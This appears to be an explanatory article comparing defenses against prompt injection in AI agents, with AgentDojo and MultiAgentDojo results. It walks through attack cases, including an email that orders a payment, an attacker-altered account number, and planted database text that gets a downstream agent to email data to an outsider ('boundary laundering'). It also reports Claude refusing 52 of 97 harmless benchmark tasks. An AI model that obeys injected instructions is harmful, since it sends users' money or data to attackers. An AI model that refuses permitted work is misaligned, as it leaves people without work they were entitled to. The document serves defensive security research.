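AgentArmor's extra checks took 20.89 seconds in the September tests. The text doesn't specify whether this is per task or per tool call, but the running times of other defenses suggest it is per task. Building the graph took about 14.5 seconds, or 69.6% of the total, largely because the dependency analyzer has to interpret what the agent has read. Assigning and checking labels took 1.13 seconds.

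Graph construction also used 13,609 tokens, the units of text that language models process and providers usually charge for. This was 72% of AgentArmor's total, which must have been about 18,900. In August, Wang and colleagues had warned that running time could double because the analyzer reads as much text as the agent does. A person waiting for a reply would notice the delay, but it would matter little for an agent that processes email overnight.

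Access to the code would resolve many of the discrepancies in the results. According to the September version, the source code, evaluation scripts and processed AgentDojo data would be released by September 30, 2025, subject to an internal company review. There is no clear evidence that they were released. BestHub's *Why AI Agents Risk Losing Control and How AgentArmor Secures Them*, a summary of an article from ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, lists open-sourcing the core framework as future work. The summary is undated, so the original article may have appeared before the deadline.

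## AgentArmor beside other defenses, 2025 to 2026

AgentArmor lets an agent read untrusted text and then works out what caused each tool call. CaMeL and Progent, two system-level defenses from earlier in 2025, limit the agent's actions based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. In the September 2025 tests, both stopped slightly more attacks than AgentArmor, but agents using them completed fewer tasks. It is unclear whether that comparison is fair, or whether AgentArmor can rely on one language model to explain why another acted.

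### The payment order under CaMeL and Progent

Consider again the user who asks for Alex's emails, one of which contains an order to make a payment.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe a planning model that sees only the user's request and some trusted background, such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program for the whole task. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, for example to summarize an email, but can't call tools. For this request the program might be one line long:

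```
emails = search_email(sender="Alex")
```

The planning model writes this line before the emails arrive and never reads them. The program contains no payment, so the instruction in the email can't cause one, whether or not CaMeL recognizes the injection.

Attacks are harder to prevent if the user asks the agent to pay a bill that Alex has emailed. The program must then contain a payment, and the quarantined model has to extract the account number from the email, so an attacker who can change that number can redirect the payment without changing the program. CaMeL has a second layer for this, an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what this layer can stop. But an operator has to choose the policies, and a policy against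 paying any account number found in an email would also block the legitimate bill. AgentArmor has the same difficulty when a reminder's recipient comes from a lookup.

Progent keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a list of rules between the agent and its tools. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the first rules from the user's request. In this example, the rules might allow only `search_email` with Alex as the sender. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the payment fails. The agent receives an error message and can carry on with the user's task.

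The rules can change as the agent learns more, which gives the attacker another opening. After reading the email, the model that writes the rules might propose allowing `create_trans`. Progent therefore compares the old policy P with the proposed policy P′, using a solver that settles such logical questions mechanically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

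A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An update that would allow new calls needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. An injection therefore can't silently expand what the agent is allowed to do, but it can still succeed if the approver is careless.

The three designs differ most when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. CaMeL's planning model must write its program without knowing what is on the list. Progent can request approval for the tools the list requires. AgentArmor either trusts the email or, if the operator has forbidden transfer execution, refuses to follow its instructions.

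### The September 2025 comparison

Wang and colleagues reported these results on AgentDojo:

| Defense | ASR | Utility | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% | – |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% | 20.89 s |
| Progent | 2% | 64% | 11.24 s |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% | 46.72 s |

The AgentArmor paper attributes CaMeL's low utility to the overhead of generating code and to its strict isolation of untrusted data. It also argues that Progent's rules contain too little information about which instruction led to which action.

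Wang and colleagues also tested SecAlign, a fine-tuning defense that reached 76% utility. It is the only rival they concede performed better than AgentArmor. But SecAlign requires a specially trained model, so its four-point advantage may partly reflect that model's general ability. In separate tests by Shi and colleagues, 4.8% of attacks succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign alone, and 0.3% succeeded when they added Progent. Wang and colleagues suggest combining SecAlign with AgentArmor in the same way.

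The remaining rivals were four simpler defenses that Wang and colleagues class as prompt-level. All four ran faster than AgentArmor but performed worse overall. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives separate GPT-4o results for three of them, measuring utility under an attack that uses knowledge of the agent's tools:

| Defense | Utility under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 69.9% |
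| Marking tool outputs as data | 66.2% |
| Running an injection detector | 32.0% |

Repeating the request adds almost no overhead and helped the agent finish more tasks than it did with no defense. These figures don't measure how many attacks succeeded, so they can't establish that the method is safe. They also understate what an agent could do, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the user's task needs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents.

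### Whether the comparison was fair

The choice of utility measure favors AgentArmor. Its 72% comes from runs without attacks, compared with 48% under attack. AgentArmor aborts the run when it detects an attack, while Progent blocks the bad call and lets the agent continue, and CaMeL's program can also continue. A comparison without attacks therefore omits the conditions where Progent and CaMeL have their clearest advantage.

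Wang and colleagues don't state which models the rival defenses ran on. The omission matters most for CaMeL, because its planning model has to write working code for tool outputs it has never seen. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the format of those outputs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to get reasonable utility, as CaMeL's developers had done in their own tests. A test without them would understate CaMeL's utility.

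Other researchers describe CaMeL's loss in task performance as smaller than the 25 points in the September table. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its performance on AgentDojo "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss "comparatively modest". But Peters-Gill and colleagues' own experiments partly support the larger figure. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. A large loss on an older model is therefore plausible, though 48% may still be too low.

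Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, close to the 2% in the September table. They also report that it maintained utility, which is harder to reconcile with a nine-point loss. The setup may explain some of the difference. Shi and colleagues always allowed tools that only read non-sensitive information, and they tested a later revision of Progent than Wang and colleagues did. They also left out two of AgentDojo's injection tasks and corrected the results for another by hand.

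Shi and colleagues measured their 1.0% attack success rate while approving every request to expand the rules, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore stopped nothing in those runs, and the result depended on the language model that wrote the rules. Refusing all expansions lowered the rate further, and careful human review brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

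### A fixed rule and a fallible graph

The main objection to AgentArmor is that the attacker's text can mislead the dependency analyzer that builds the graph, even though the label checks are fixed.

Wang and colleagues concede that CaMeL offers a "theoretically better defense" for this reason. Their admission that AgentArmor's method doesn't resist adaptive attacks comes from a comparison of four ways to find dependencies:

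| Method | How it looks for the cause | Handles special cases | Utility | Resists adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-based | A small classifier uses the model's attention scores for each text | No | Low | Yes |
| Prompt retrieval | An algorithm searches for a smaller set of texts that gives nearly as good an output | No | Medium | No |
| kNN-LM | The method removes a document and measures the change in the output's probabilities | No | High | No |
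| Language-model judge | A second model reads the texts and names the cause | Yes | High | No |

AgentArmor uses the judge because it is the only method rated as able to handle special cases such as conditional requests and transfer execution. The attention-based method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which commercial model providers rarely allow.

This choice is defensible because AgentArmor keeps most ordinary tasks working and requires no change to the agent or its model. CaMeL replaces the agent's usual loop with a program written in advance, though Progent also leaves the agent unchanged. The analyzer also makes an attack harder, since the attacker now has to persuade the agent to pay and mislead the analyzer about why it did so. This may help, but Wang and colleagues haven't measured how much.

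CaMeL's protection also has gaps, because its interpreter can miss some of the implicit flows that Denning described, which arise when untrusted data determines which branch of the program runs. Programmers can fix the interpreter to track these flows, but it is much harder to guarantee that a language model will never misread text written to deceive it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its rules, and that malicious tool outputs may lead its update mechanism to loosen them. Even so, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that Progent held up against attacks refined by trial and error, while fixed benchmarks often overstated the protection other defenses gave. AgentArmor's own developers measured its 3% figure on a fixed set of attacks, so that figure could also overstate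 its protection.

### Other ways to decide what influenced an action

Several other designs avoid asking a model to name the cause of an action. IPIGuard, from 2025, uses the user's request to plan a graph of tool calls before the agent reads outside data, and the agent then follows that graph. AgentArmor's graph instead records what seems to have happened. In the email example, IPIGuard's planned graph would not include a payment. Like CaMeL, IPIGuard has difficulty with tasks whose steps become clear only after the agent has read something.

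CausalArmor, from 2026, measures influence by removing pieces of text. If the agent becomes much less likely to make the payment once Alex's email is gone, the email probably caused it. For an action a, a context C and a piece of text s, a simple version of the measure is

influence of s = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C without s).

This tests the agent's behavior instead of relying on the analyzer's judgment. But the test can miss a cause that appears twice. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one may change little because the other remains. A harmless lookup can also score highly. For example, if the agent looks up an address to send a reminder, it can't reach the right person without that result.

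In May 2026, Microsoft added labels from a system called FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Like AgentArmor, FIDES gives data separate confidentiality and integrity labels. Shi and colleagues describe it as a form of taint tracking. FIDES doesn't have to judge which text the model acted on, so an attacker can't persuade it to remove a label. But the operator has to label the data sources in advance, and a wrong label would undermine the checks that follow. AgentArmor's property registry has the same weakness.

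### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covered a single agent, but in many systems one agent now delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's developers, showed in October 2026 that protecting each agent separately isn't enough.

In their example, a user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarizing job applicants' details. A coordinating agent gets the details from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. All three run CaMeL. An attacker has planted text in the database asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents follow their original programs, but the coordinator's instruction to the notification agent includes the summary, which still contains the attacker's request. The notification agent's planning model treats the whole instruction as coming from its user and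 writes a program that also emails the data to the attacker.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted as it crosses from one agent to the next. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the problem can arise in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. AgentArmor would probably be vulnerable too if it guarded each agent separately, because it would treat the coordinator's message as the user prompt, which it gives high integrity.

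Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and its program can fetch the data while it runs. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each piece of data keeps the record of where it came from.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration, with CaMeL's data policies switched off. The table also gives each model's utility on the original AgentDojo, without attacks or defenses.

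| Model | AgentDojo utility | ASR, no defense | ASR, CaMeL on each agent | ASR, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.3% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered utility by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL did, and by less than one point more for the two strongest models. The proof and the tests cover only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. Multi-CaMeL also has the same trouble with implicit flows as the interpreter.

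Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute Claude's modest utility score to its refusal of harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like a security test. They count 52 refusals in 97 tasks on MultiAgentDojo, which would leave at most 46% of the tasks completed. Claude completed 69.1% in the runs without a defense, so the count can't describe those runs unless Claude finished some of the tasks it had refused.

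None of AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded against undefended GPT-5.5, so they can't show which of AgentArmor, Progent or CaMeL would protect that model best. They also don't show that the model is safe without a defense. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks to the models and succeeded against every frontier model tested.
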